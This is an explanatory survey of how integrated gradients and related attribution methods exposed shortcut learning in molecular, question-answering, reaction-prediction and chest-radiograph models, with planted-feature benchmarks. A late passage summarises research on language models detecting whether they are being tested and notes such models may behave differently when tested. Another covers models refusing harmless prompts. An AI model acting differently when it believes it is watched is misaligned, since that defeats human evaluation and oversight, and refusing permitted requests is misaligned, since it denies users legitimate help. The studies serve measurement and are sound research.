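One test used molecules collected for ADRB2, a receptor protein, in the DUD-E dataset. Under the hypothesis that binding requires a benzene ring with a two-carbon chain leading to a positively charged amine, 934 molecules were binders and 14,290 were non-binders. The graph network reached a model AUC of 1.0 on held-out molecules, but its attribution-AUC was 0.11, meaning that the atoms in the rule usually ranked below the other atoms. Only the charged amine consistently ranked high.

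A network that relied only on the amine would still give a molecule a high score if the rest of the pattern were removed. The experimenters tested this by making a small edit to a binder that the network had scored at 0.999. The edit broke the binding rule and made the molecule a non-binder, but the network still scored it at 0.995.

The amine is a core feature because it is part of the rule. The network wrongly treated it as sufficient, presumably because the dataset had few molecules that contained the charged amine but not the rest of the pattern. A search for highlighted features outside the rule would have missed this error.

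(The figure of 0.11 needs some caution. If the average again included non-binders, as in the main experiment, it would be dominated by them, and many of those may have a benzene ring but no charged amine. In such molecules a low attribution for the ring is no mistake.)

The test applies to the combination of a dataset and a type of network, because the network trained on invented labels is not the one that would predict real binding. McCloskey and colleagues think the same bias would probably affect the real task, but they did not test this.

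### Why balanced data may not be enough

Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, looked for properties of the data that cause such errors. They studied simpler models that receive a molecule as a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 bits recording which small fragments it contains. Each of their four datasets had 600 active and 600 inactive molecules from ZINC, labeled by a rule that required active molecules to contain three chemical groups.

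Integrated gradients is poorly suited to two of the three model types, random forests and naive Bayes, so Sundar and Colwell used *sufficient input subsets*, a method that searches for a small set of bits that keeps the score almost unchanged when all the other bits are zero. They traced these bits back to atoms and compared the atoms with the rule. Many models had very high AUCs, but their attributions matched the rule poorly. Attributions for logistic regression tended to miss atoms that belonged to the rule, and those for random forests tended to include atoms that didn't. As in the earlier study, the misplaced attributions were used to construct molecules that the models misclassified.

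One dataset's rule for activity required a benzene, an alkyne (a carbon–carbon triple bond) and a hydroxyl (an oxygen with a hydrogen). Benzene was not among the 20 features most correlated with activity, so using it would have done little to improve the models' accuracy. Sundar and Colwell added inactive molecules that had some of the required groups but not all. The models then missed fewer of the rule's atoms, but they still used irrelevant ones and could still be made to misclassify molecules.

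Many of the irrelevant atoms belonged to ethers, which often occurred together with benzenes and alkynes in the dataset. Sundar and Colwell measured correlations between fragments in a random sample of four million ZINC molecules and found that many of the dataset's spurious correlations were already present there. When they corrected for this background, the three strongest remaining correlations were between the alkyne, the benzene and the hydroxyl, which are the groups in the rule. The background correlations may also explain why McCloskey and colleagues' networks went wrong on balanced data, since balancing the groups in a rule doesn't remove their correlations with other fragments.

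The attributions from logistic regression and random forests disagreed about as much on real activity data as on the invented rules. Sundar and Colwell infer that at least one of the two must be wrong. That may be true of the chemistry, but both attributions could still correctly describe their models if the models use different rules.

### A shortcut that isn't in the molecule

*Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* (Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee, 2021) applied integrated gradients to the Molecular Transformer, a model of real chemical reactions. The model translates a string of text representing the starting materials into another string representing the product. It predicted the correct product for about 90% of reactions taken from US patents.

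Every atom of the starting materials matters for writing the product correctly, so attributing the probability of one product would highlight nearly everything. Kovács and colleagues instead chose reactions with two plausible products and attributed the difference between the two products' probabilities. They used a string of full stops as the baseline, because full stops only separate molecules in this notation. They considered a group important if it received clearly more than an equal share of the difference.

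In one oxidation, the model only slightly favoured the correct product, with a probability of 0.43 against about 0.405. The attributions highlighted two methyl groups that determine the outcome. The model also correctly predicted two similar reactions from the literature, which suggests that it had learned the chemistry.

In a Friedel–Crafts acylation, a new group attaches to a benzene ring, and the group already on the ring largely determines where. Fluorine directs the new group to the opposite position, called *para*, while some other groups direct it to *meta*, one place closer. The model correctly predicted the *para* product for a ring with fluorine, but the attributions gave the fluorine almost no credit. When Kovács and colleagues replaced the fluorine with groups that direct to *meta*, the model still predicted *para*.

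The patents contain so many more *para* than *meta* reactions of this kind that always answering *para* would be right 98% of the time on the training data. An attribution map can't highlight this shortcut, because it relies on a frequency in the dataset and no atom in the input corresponds to it. The evidence was the missing credit for fluorine, which someone without training in chemistry would probably have overlooked.

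The attributions were less informative in the edited molecules. In one, the attribution for a *meta*-directing group correctly favoured the *meta* product, but the model still predicted *para*. Across the examples, Kovács and colleagues found no correlation between a group's attribution and its real directing effect.

To test whether the data caused the shortcut, they trained the model on artificial reactions in different proportions and tested it on equal numbers of both types:

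| Training reactions, *para* : *meta* | Predictions on the balanced test |
|---|---|
| 3,100 : 3,100 | Quickly reached equal numbers of each |
| 2,790 : 310 | Favoured *para*, but less so after longer training |
| 3,000 : 30 | Never learned to predict *meta* |

The architecture can therefore learn the distinction. The most biased set also had only 30 *meta* reactions, from three starting compounds instead of ten, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a skewed ratio from that of too few examples.

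Kovács and colleagues found another problem with the headline accuracy by comparing molecules, without using attributions. Many test reactions closely resembled reactions in the training set. When they kept reactions with similar products out of the test set, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.9%, and to 74.6% with a stricter limit on similarity. A second model, which represents molecules as graphs, lost about as much accuracy.

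### Later benchmarks and a challenge

Researchers still apply integrated gradients to binding models when the true rule for binding is unknown. In *GRIPHIN*, Rose, Seidel and Langer (2026) use it to show which regions of a protein's binding site contributed to a predicted binding strength, and describe this use as qualitative. Biased data also remains a concern. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (2025) argues that traces of individual chemists' styles confound activity prediction on public benchmarks. A style may be spread over a whole molecule, which would make it hard to recognise from a map of single atoms.

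Benchmarks with known rules grew out of the same idea as attribution-AUC. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, provide real molecules and the atoms that should explain each label. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) uses this benchmark to compare its own method with integrated gradients and others. Its main measure is also an AUC over atoms, but it is computed only for molecules that have the required structure, which avoids the problem of missing groups.

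These benchmarks use trained networks, so a poor score still has two possible explanations. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *WOMBAT* by setting the weights by hand. They built 14 message-passing networks that each detect one molecular pattern, and found no errors when they checked them on millions of molecules.

Matuszek and colleagues gave each network two alternative final layers. With the smoother one, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns. With the other, which takes a maximum over atoms, it did so for only one pattern. The scoring may explain some of the gap. If a pattern occurs twice in a molecule, a maximum sends the gradient to only one copy, but they expect both to be highlighted. McCloskey and colleagues' measure would have accepted either copy.

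But some errors with the smoother layer are real. For one pattern, about 15% of the molecules had imperfect rankings. For another, only two did, and in one of them a carbon outside the pattern received more credit than an amine inside it, even though removing that carbon would not change the prediction. The carbon gets credit because integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path of blends in which every atom is only partly present. At some of these blends, the pattern alone is not quite enough to trigger the detector, and a little more of the carbon helps push it over the threshold. The carbon's gradient is positive there, which adds to its total.

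A low attribution-AUC therefore doesn't prove by itself that a model uses a shortcut, and McCloskey and colleagues' conclusion depends on their edited molecules. Matuszek and colleagues stress that their networks show only that such errors are possible, and that nobody knows how common they are in trained networks. They also built a second version of one network, adding redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. Both versions give the same predictions for real molecules, but in the second, integrated gradients spreads credit to atoms outside the pattern. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because that axiom covers only networks that give the same output for every possible input, including the half-present atoms along the path.

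## What did attributions reveal in models of text and of medical images?

Anyone who speaks English can say which words of a question ought to matter, whereas judging an attribution map of a molecule takes a chemist. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used this to examine three trained question-answering networks, one for images, one for tables and one for passages of text. They attributed each network's answers to the words of the question and looked for attributions that made no sense. Then they altered the questions to see whether the network failed as the attributions suggested.

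### Questions about images

The visual network received a photograph and a question and chose among 3,000 possible answers. It answered 61.1% of the validation questions correctly, while the best system at the time scored 66.7%.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used a baseline that paired the same photograph with an empty question, made only of padding tokens. They kept the photograph because they wanted to study the words alone. By completeness, the words' attributions then add up to how much the question raised the answer's probability above its value with the photograph alone.

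They left out every case in which the network gave the same top answer to the empty question. Integrated gradients explains a difference between input and baseline, and in these cases the answer did not differ. But leaving them out hides the most extreme form of the fault, in which the network would have given its answer without any question at all. With every question emptied, the network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, so it got about 27% of the questions right from the photograph alone.

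The network was shown a photograph of a brick building and asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". It correctly answered "very". Only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had high attributions. When the experimenters asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking, the network still answered "very".

To measure this over the whole validation set, Mudrakarta and colleagues listed the words that most often had the highest attribution in a question, and deleted all other words from every question. Keeping only the word "color" preserved more than half of the original accuracy, though the network keeps 44.3% with no words at all. The next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the network uses such words to work out what type of answer to give, such as a colour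 or a number, and then picks an answer of that type that suits the photograph.

In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently received little attribution, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

The strongest evidence comes from phrases that add nothing to a question's meaning. The experimenters built three of them from words with high attributions and three from words without:

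| Phrase placed before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| These three combined | 19% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| These three combined | 46.9% |

The combined figures treat a question as lost if any of the three phrases makes the network fail.

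Adding any phrase to the front of a question makes it unlike the questions in the training data, and that alone might cause errors. The fall to 19% would therefore be weak evidence about the attributions without the second group. Accuracy fell by about 14 points with the comparison phrases, which measure this general effect, and by 42 with the phrases built from highly attributed words. Length doesn't explain the gap, since "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and the first did far more damage. Three handwritten phrases in each group are too few to determine the size of the effect, but the attributions clearly helped to predict which phrases would do harm.

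### Questions about tables and passages

The second network, Neural Programmer, answers a question about a table by choosing four operations and the columns to apply them to. Mudrakarta and colleagues attributed the choice of operations to the words of the question, and found that words like "at" and "not" often triggered an operation. Four content-free phrases built from such triggers, when combined, reduced the network's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Two of the four reduced it to 5.6%, while two comparison phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", reduced it only to 27.1%.

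For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals", one of the operations the network chose was "first", which picks the top row. The answer was right only because the table happened to list the nations in order of gold medals. To check how often the network depended on such coincidences, the experimenters tested it on an existing set of perturbed tables, where its accuracy fell to 23%.

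They also ran the network on tables without a question. On tables of medal counts, it tended to choose an operation that excludes the last row, and the attributions pointed to column names such as "rank", "gold" and "nation". Medal tables often end with a row of totals, which would distort any calculation that included it. The network had apparently learned to drop the last row of anything that looked like a medal table, so it would drop a real country if the table had no totals. Attributions to the words of the question could not have shown this shortcut, because it depends on the table.

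Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to predict when an attack devised by Robin Jia and Percy Liang would fool the third network, which finds answers in passages of text. The attack adds a misleading sentence to a passage, written to resemble an answer without changing the correct one. Mudrakarta's team checked 1,000 such cases to see whether the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective from the question that had a high attribution. The attack fooled the network 37% of the time when such a word was missing and 60% of the time when none was.

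For example, one question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and "Australia" had a high attribution. A false sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand didn't make the network answer wrongly, but a repaired sentence about its rank in Australia did. The repaired sentence was also at the start of the passage, as were two of the other four in the published examples, and that position may have helped the attack. The comparison over 1,000 cases is better evidence because its attack sentences were written without knowledge of the attributions.

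### Misplaced and missing attribution

These networks had two faults. A network may give weight to a word that shouldn't matter, like "at" in a question about a table, and this appears on an attribution map as misplaced attribution. It may also give no weight to a word that should matter, like "symmetrical" in the question about the bricks, and this appears as missing attribution. The two faults often occur together because the attributions have a fixed sum, so attribution that doesn't go to the important words has to go elsewhere.

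In the 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to recognise what type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. Most of the attributions matched rules that people had already written for this task, such as treating "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer. But in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish, the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question. The network's answer was correct, so a test score would not have revealed the problem. This is a single example, and replacing the name with another would have been an easy way to confirm it.

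Readers can spot the second fault only if they know what should have been highlighted, as the chemists did when fluorine received almost no attribution in the reaction model. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of harmful-content detection, for example, attributions were weak and spread out in toxic comments that the model failed to flag. The study links this pattern to subtle or implicit toxicity, but it may be partly arithmetic. If the attributions explain the toxicity score and a comment scores about as low as the baseline, then by completeness they must add up to almost zero.

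A developer also has to test for the two faults in opposite ways. If a word seems to have too much weight, she can change it in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. If it seems to have too little, she can change it in a way that *should* affect the answer and see whether the answer stays the same. The second test is needed because a zero attribution doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the tag got no credit although removing it would have taken the score to zero.

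A word with high attribution isn't necessarily spurious. *DBR* (2025), a method for training language models to avoid shortcuts, computes integrated gradients for each word and treats the words with the highest attributions as shortcuts. That rule would select "how many" as readily as "charles" in the question classifier. The method also scores each word by the length of its attribution vector, which discards the sign, so a word that counted against the prediction can rank as high as one that counted for it.

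### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. Many had trained their networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, preprint 2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) calls this near worst-case confounding, because every systematic difference between the two sources predicts the label perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the disease.

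To find out what such networks learn, they built a dataset of the same kind. The positives were 408 radiographs that a public repository had collected from scientific publications and websites. The negatives were 112,120 radiographs from the NIH in the United States, whose images Zech and colleagues had also used. A second dataset came from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 1,596 positive images from a regional hospital system and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital. (These are the sizes of the collections before the experimenters removed unsuitable images, such as side views.)

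Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their performance on the Spanish images. The Allen School (2021), the authors' department at the University of Washington, described this as a halving of accuracy. However, the study measured AUC, and halving a score near 1 would leave it no better than guessing, so the figure presumably refers to the part above 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues expected the Spanish dataset to cause less trouble because its images came from one region, but networks trained on it also did much worse on the other dataset.

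The drop could also have occurred because the networks were too complex, or because the positive images from publications showed more obvious signs of disease. The experimenters tried simpler models, and they relabeled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The gap remained in both cases.

DeGrave and colleagues made their attribution maps with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. They used COVID-negative training images as the baselines, so a marker typical of negative images can receive credit when it is absent from the image being explained. They got similar maps with baselines from the other dataset.

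The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the letters that technicians place on an image to show left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources. The maps also frequently highlighted arrows and notes, which appeared only in the images from publications. Other highlighted areas included the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. On one positive radiograph, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

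DeGrave and colleagues justify their choice of method partly by claiming that such methods are guaranteed to credit important pixels and no unimportant ones. The axioms don't guarantee this, as the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows. But the diagnosis doesn't depend on the guarantee, because they also tested it by changing the images.

They swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. This is direct evidence that the network relied on the markers in this pair of images, but it doesn't show how much they matter on average.

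The maps also suggested that the networks used the position of the shoulders, which tended to be at the top edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. When the experimenters moved the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

For a broader view, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to turn negative radiographs into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs in ways that fit the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image. These changes show how the two sources differ, but the classifiers don't necessarily use those differences. However, the classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to their new class, so the changes must have included most of what the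 classifiers relied on.

Testing at a new hospital would not have exposed all of this. The networks' ability to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction the X-ray was taken from, carried over well from one dataset to the other, so a shortcut based on such a feature can keep working on external images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They did not measure this directly, but inferred it from the half that was lost and the shortcuts that may explain part of the rest.

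DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

Later work found similar problems by other means. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one image property to check whether that property could separate positive from negative cases. Both sharpness and contrast could in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, but neither could in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A heatmap would be a poor way to find such a shortcut, because sharpness has no particular location to highlight. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examined a classifier that detected COVID-19 with a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. The classifier was built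 on PubMedCLIP, a general medical model pretrained on unlabeled data. A method related to LRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated positive images as similar because of the text printed on them.

### Diagnoses from 2025 and 2026

Larger and very different models have replaced the question-answering networks of 2017 and 2018 and the COVID-19 classifiers of 2020. Researchers still use integrated gradients to make the same kinds of diagnosis, although the confirming experiments are often weaker.

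*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2025) studied a network that grades diabetic eye disease. Its test photographs often had spots in the same places, probably from dust or smudges on the camera lens. The heatmaps, especially those from integrated gradients, highlighted the spots in every grade of the disease except one, in which the spot lay on a blood vessel and was hard to see. The study suggests that the spots may have contributed to the network's poor results. Removing them from the photographs and running the network again would test this. If the spots did contribute, the network may have treated dust as lesions. That is probably not a shortcut in the sense used here, because the network had trained on photographs from a different source, and spots that appear in nearly every grade can't help to tell the grades apart.

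A map of a medical image can also look right when the model is wrong. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested networks on images with parts masked out and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest radiographs. The accuracy scores showed no such evidence for glaucoma, but the paper warns that a map may highlight the correct region of the eye while the model uses the wrong feature within it. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) blames shortcuts on a routine step that removes everything but the brain from a scan. The study compared LRP heatmaps and also trained identical networks on black-and-white versions of the scans, which lose the contrast between grey and white matter that should help with the diagnosis.

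In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked for words that make language models refuse harmless requests, such as "kill" in a question about killing time on a flight. For each of 25 models, they trained a much smaller network to imitate its refusals. They computed integrated gradients on this smaller network, then had another language model write harmless prompts around the three words with the highest scores. This produced 450,000 prompts, of which 30,000 drew refusals from at least five models.

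The attributions describe the imitations, so they alone are not certain evidence about the models. Pu and colleagues therefore measured refusals on the models themselves and confirmed that many of the prompts cause trouble. Their scores divide each word's attribution by the word's frequency in English. This brings out unusual words like "sneak", but it would have hidden the fault in Neural Programmer, where the triggers were among the most common words in the language.

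The closest recent counterpart to the 2018 study is *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), which asked small language models whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The paper attributed the difference between the logits for "Evaluation" and "Deployment" to the tokens of the prompt in Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Many of the top tokens in Phi-3 Mini were formatting, such as the marks that separate multiple-choice options.

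They then had a language model rewrite 200 prompts that the models had confidently classed as tests, removing words that pointed to a test and adding words that pointed to real use. This changed the answer for 59.5% of the prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% with Phi-3 Medium. When they also shifted the models' internal activations away from "test", the figures rose to 69.5% and 78.0%.

The evidence that small models rely on format is weaker than these numbers make it seem. Singh and Chaudhary generated the 300 prompts for their attributions to contain formatting cues and artificial-looking details, so it's unsurprising that the attributions highlighted them. They used 50 steps, while other studies needed hundreds for language models. Format also isn't obviously a spurious feature for this task, since a multiple-choice question is more likely to come from a test. Their comparison covers rewriting,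 shifting the activations, and both together, but not equally thorough rewrites that ignored the attributions. Those rewrites would have served as a control, as "tell me" and "answer this" did in 2018, and shown how many of the changed answers were due to the words that integrated gradients had picked out.

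## How well do attributions point to a spurious feature planted on purpose?

The diagnoses above mostly began with a suspicious-looking map. They show that attributions can expose a shortcut, but not how often attributions miss one, because missed shortcuts go unreported. Nobody has a complete list of the features a network uses on a natural dataset, so researchers cannot check its maps against one. They therefore plant a spurious feature, train a network on the altered data, and test whether the attributions point to that feature.

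Planting a spurious feature tests an attribution method only if the network relies on that feature. Classifiers sometimes ignore a planted correlation, as in the audio experiment described earlier, and a map that leaves out an ignored feature is correct. Experimenters therefore have to verify reliance before they can blame the method for missing the feature. The quality of this check varies across the studies below.

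### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to distinguish birds from dogs. To check that the network relied on the backgrounds, they gave it backgrounds with no animals, and it sorted sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy.

They then compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with two reference masks. Their measure was SSIM, an index of how alike two images are, with 1 for identical. The ideal mask puts all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. Integrated gradients reached 0.70, the highest of the 15, though gradient times input and one version of LRP reached 0.69, which is within the margin of error. Expected gradients reached 0.63. (An SSIM of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the attribution fell on the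 background. It measures visual similarity to the mask.)

The relaxed mask also gives the animal no weight, but it weights the background by the same method's attributions for that background without an animal. Integrated gradients scored 0.85 against this mask, and all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The relaxed mask is easier to match because it comes partly from the method's own attributions. A map that highlights only a few patches of sky differs from the ideal mask, which weights the whole background equally, but it can still match the same method's map of the empty sky. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 against the ideal mask and 0.98 against the relaxed one.

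Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute that the ideal mask is the right answer. They found that a network trained on this dataset also does well on the animals alone. The 97% therefore shows that the background is enough for a correct answer, but not that the network ignores the animal. The earlier model $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - c - 2s)$ has the same property, since the lungs or the tag alone can raise its score to 1. A map that gave the dog some credit could describe such a network accurately and still lose points. Zhou and colleagues also note that a dog-shaped hole in a bamboo forest shows that a dog is there, so a map that neatly leaves out the dog could mean that the network uses its outline.

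### Making the other features useless

Zhou and colleagues designed their own test so that a network has no alternative to the planted feature:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are coin tosses and nothing about the bird predicts them.
2. Alter the images whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others unchanged.
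3. Train a network on the result and keep it only if its test accuracy exceeds 95%.

A network that doesn't use the planted change has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, or 50% for coin tosses. A network that gets 95% of a test set right is therefore almost certainly using the change.

Zhou and colleagues used five kinds of change: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels, and a watermark. Of 100 networks, 70 passed the accuracy threshold. For each of these, they added up the absolute attributions inside the region that the change could affect and divided by the total for the image. This share should be close to 100% however small the region is, because nothing outside it helps to predict the label.

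No method consistently came close. The experiments didn't include integrated gradients with a single baseline, but they did include Gradient SHAP, a close relative of expected gradients, with the whole test set as baselines. It did best, with an average share of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image and a random map would have scored 40%. The average pixel inside the region therefore received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside, but almost a third of the total still fell on pixels that could not have helped.

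Some of that third may be noise of the kind Miglani and colleagues found, which a measure that uses absolute values counts in full. If the attributions outside the region cancel out, a developer who summed them with their signs would get a better result than 69%.

The methods often did better on images with a watermark than on images where its absence was the clue. Zhou and colleagues think the network probably detects the watermark and predicts the negative class by default when there is none. The problem of the missing marker also occurs in trained networks, then, so an attribution map can mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

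They also varied how visible each change was, for example by using watermark text from 7 to 15 pixels high. Gradient SHAP gave the watermark region a larger share as the text grew. The other combinations of method and change showed no consistent trend. So Gradient SHAP, the best-performing method, did worst on the smallest watermarks, which a developer is least likely to notice without help.

### A ball beside the cat

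In Zhou and colleagues' design, the label is no longer related to the birds. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) kept the real task and added a ball to every cat picture but no dog picture. In a second dataset, apples always appeared in front of an apple tree, while other fruits had varied backgrounds. They verified reliance by removing the planted feature from the test images, which lowered the biased networks' accuracy by 17 to 25 percentage points. They also trained reference networks on data without the planted feature.

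The ball's share of the attribution rose from about 0.05–0.1 in the reference networks to 0.3–0.8 in the biased ones, depending on the method and the network. The increase was clear for all four methods tested, including integrated gradients with a black baseline. On the fruit images, integrated gradients and LRP gave the most stable results.

The maps for dogs were less trustworthy. They highlighted the dog, but replacing the highlighted regions with random values hardly changed the biased networks' predictions. One explanation is that these networks check for a ball and otherwise predict "dog". However, Schaaf and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the reference networks, with the two animals reversed, so a network may rely mainly on evidence for one class even without a planted feature.

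### Planted words

A similar test for text uses nonsense words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added new tokens to the vocabulary of two kinds of network, BERT and an older recurrent type called an LSTM, and inserted them into three collections of texts. They used three types of shortcut:

- **One word:** a single token determines the label.
- **Word in context:** the token determines the label only if another special token is present.
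- **Ordered pair:** two tokens determine the label by their order, and neither predicts it alone.

For example, "zeroa" before "onea" makes the label 0 even if the review is favourable. The experimenters added such examples to the original data, increasing its size by 20%. They also inserted single tokens from the two-token rules into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the network could not treat a strange token alone as a sign that a rule applied.

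To verify that networks relied on the planted tokens, the researchers used test sets in which every label followed the planted rule. Networks trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right, and networks trained only on the original data got 50%. The ordinary words were therefore no help on these test sets, so the networks trained on the mixed data must have used the planted tokens.

The main measure was *precision@k*. If the shortcut has $k$ tokens, it is the fraction of them among the $k$ highest-ranked tokens, averaged over the test set $D$:

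$$\text{p@}k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}.$$

A method that ranks one token of a pair first and the other fifth scores 0.5 for that text. Picking two words at random from a 20-word review would score about 0.1. For short film reviews, the results were:

| Network and method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
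| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in output. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector at each word's embedding. It has no sign, and it doesn't satisfy completeness, so it doesn't divide the prediction among the words. On BERT, it still found the planted words almost every time, and its lowest score across the nine combinations of shortcut and dataset was 0.87.

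Although integrated gradients was meant to improve on the gradient at the input, the gradient norm can also do well on BERT because precision depends only on how words are ranked. When the sigmoid that turns BERT's logit into a probability saturates, it shrinks the gradients of all the words by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Saturation inside the network could still change the ranking, and the gradient norm did much worse on the LSTM. For single words in a collection of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, it scored 0.37 on that model, while integrated gradients scored 1.00. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy.

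The baseline mattered more than the number of steps. The table shows attributions for the logit, using the mask token (a placeholder for a hidden word) as the baseline for BERT and the zero embedding for the LSTM. On BERT's ordered pairs, replacing the mask token with the padding token lowered the precision from 0.71 to 0.14. With the zero embedding, integrating along the path did not improve precision, since integrated gradients matched gradient times input on all nine combinations. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference in most cases.

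Filippova and Ebert (2022) later summarized this work in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, where they recommend the gradient norm for checking BERT classifiers that take a single text. This advice is narrower than the table might suggest. The experiments used one training run per network, the shortcuts were tokens that a map can highlight, and both architectures are now old. Filippova and Ebert say the test would have to be repeated for a shortcut based on syntax.

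### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

The planted-feature tests check whether a map highlights the right feature. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested something more basic, whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Their *randomization test* replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and moving down one layer or block at a time, and compares each new map with the original. A second version trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

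Guided backpropagation, one of the older heatmap methods that violate Sensitivity (a), produced almost the same maps throughout the randomization. For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the rank correlation between absolute attributions stayed high. But the rank correlation between signed attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

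The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x_i'$. In a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with a black baseline, the attribution of pixel $i$ is $w_i x_i$. (The 2018 paper gives half of this, because of a stray factor of $\alpha$ in the integral.) Consider four pixels with brightness (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8) and two sets of random weights:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
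|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Attributions A | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| Weights B | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Attributions B | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.56 |

The two models weight every pixel differently, but both maps show two dark pixels and two bright ones. The effect is strongest for images such as handwritten digits, where most of the background is exactly black. For these images, any network's map has the shape of the digit, even if the network was trained on random labels. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. The same multiplication helps a white hospital tag stand out in the map of a dark radiograph.

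Visual likeness is arguably the wrong measure. A pixel with the same value as the baseline can't have contributed to the difference between the two outputs, so the map should be blank there, and completeness depends on the same factor that causes the likeness. The signed correlations from the 2018 study support this argument, because they show that the attribution values changed with the weights. In the example, the attributions of pixels 3 and 4 change sign between the two models.

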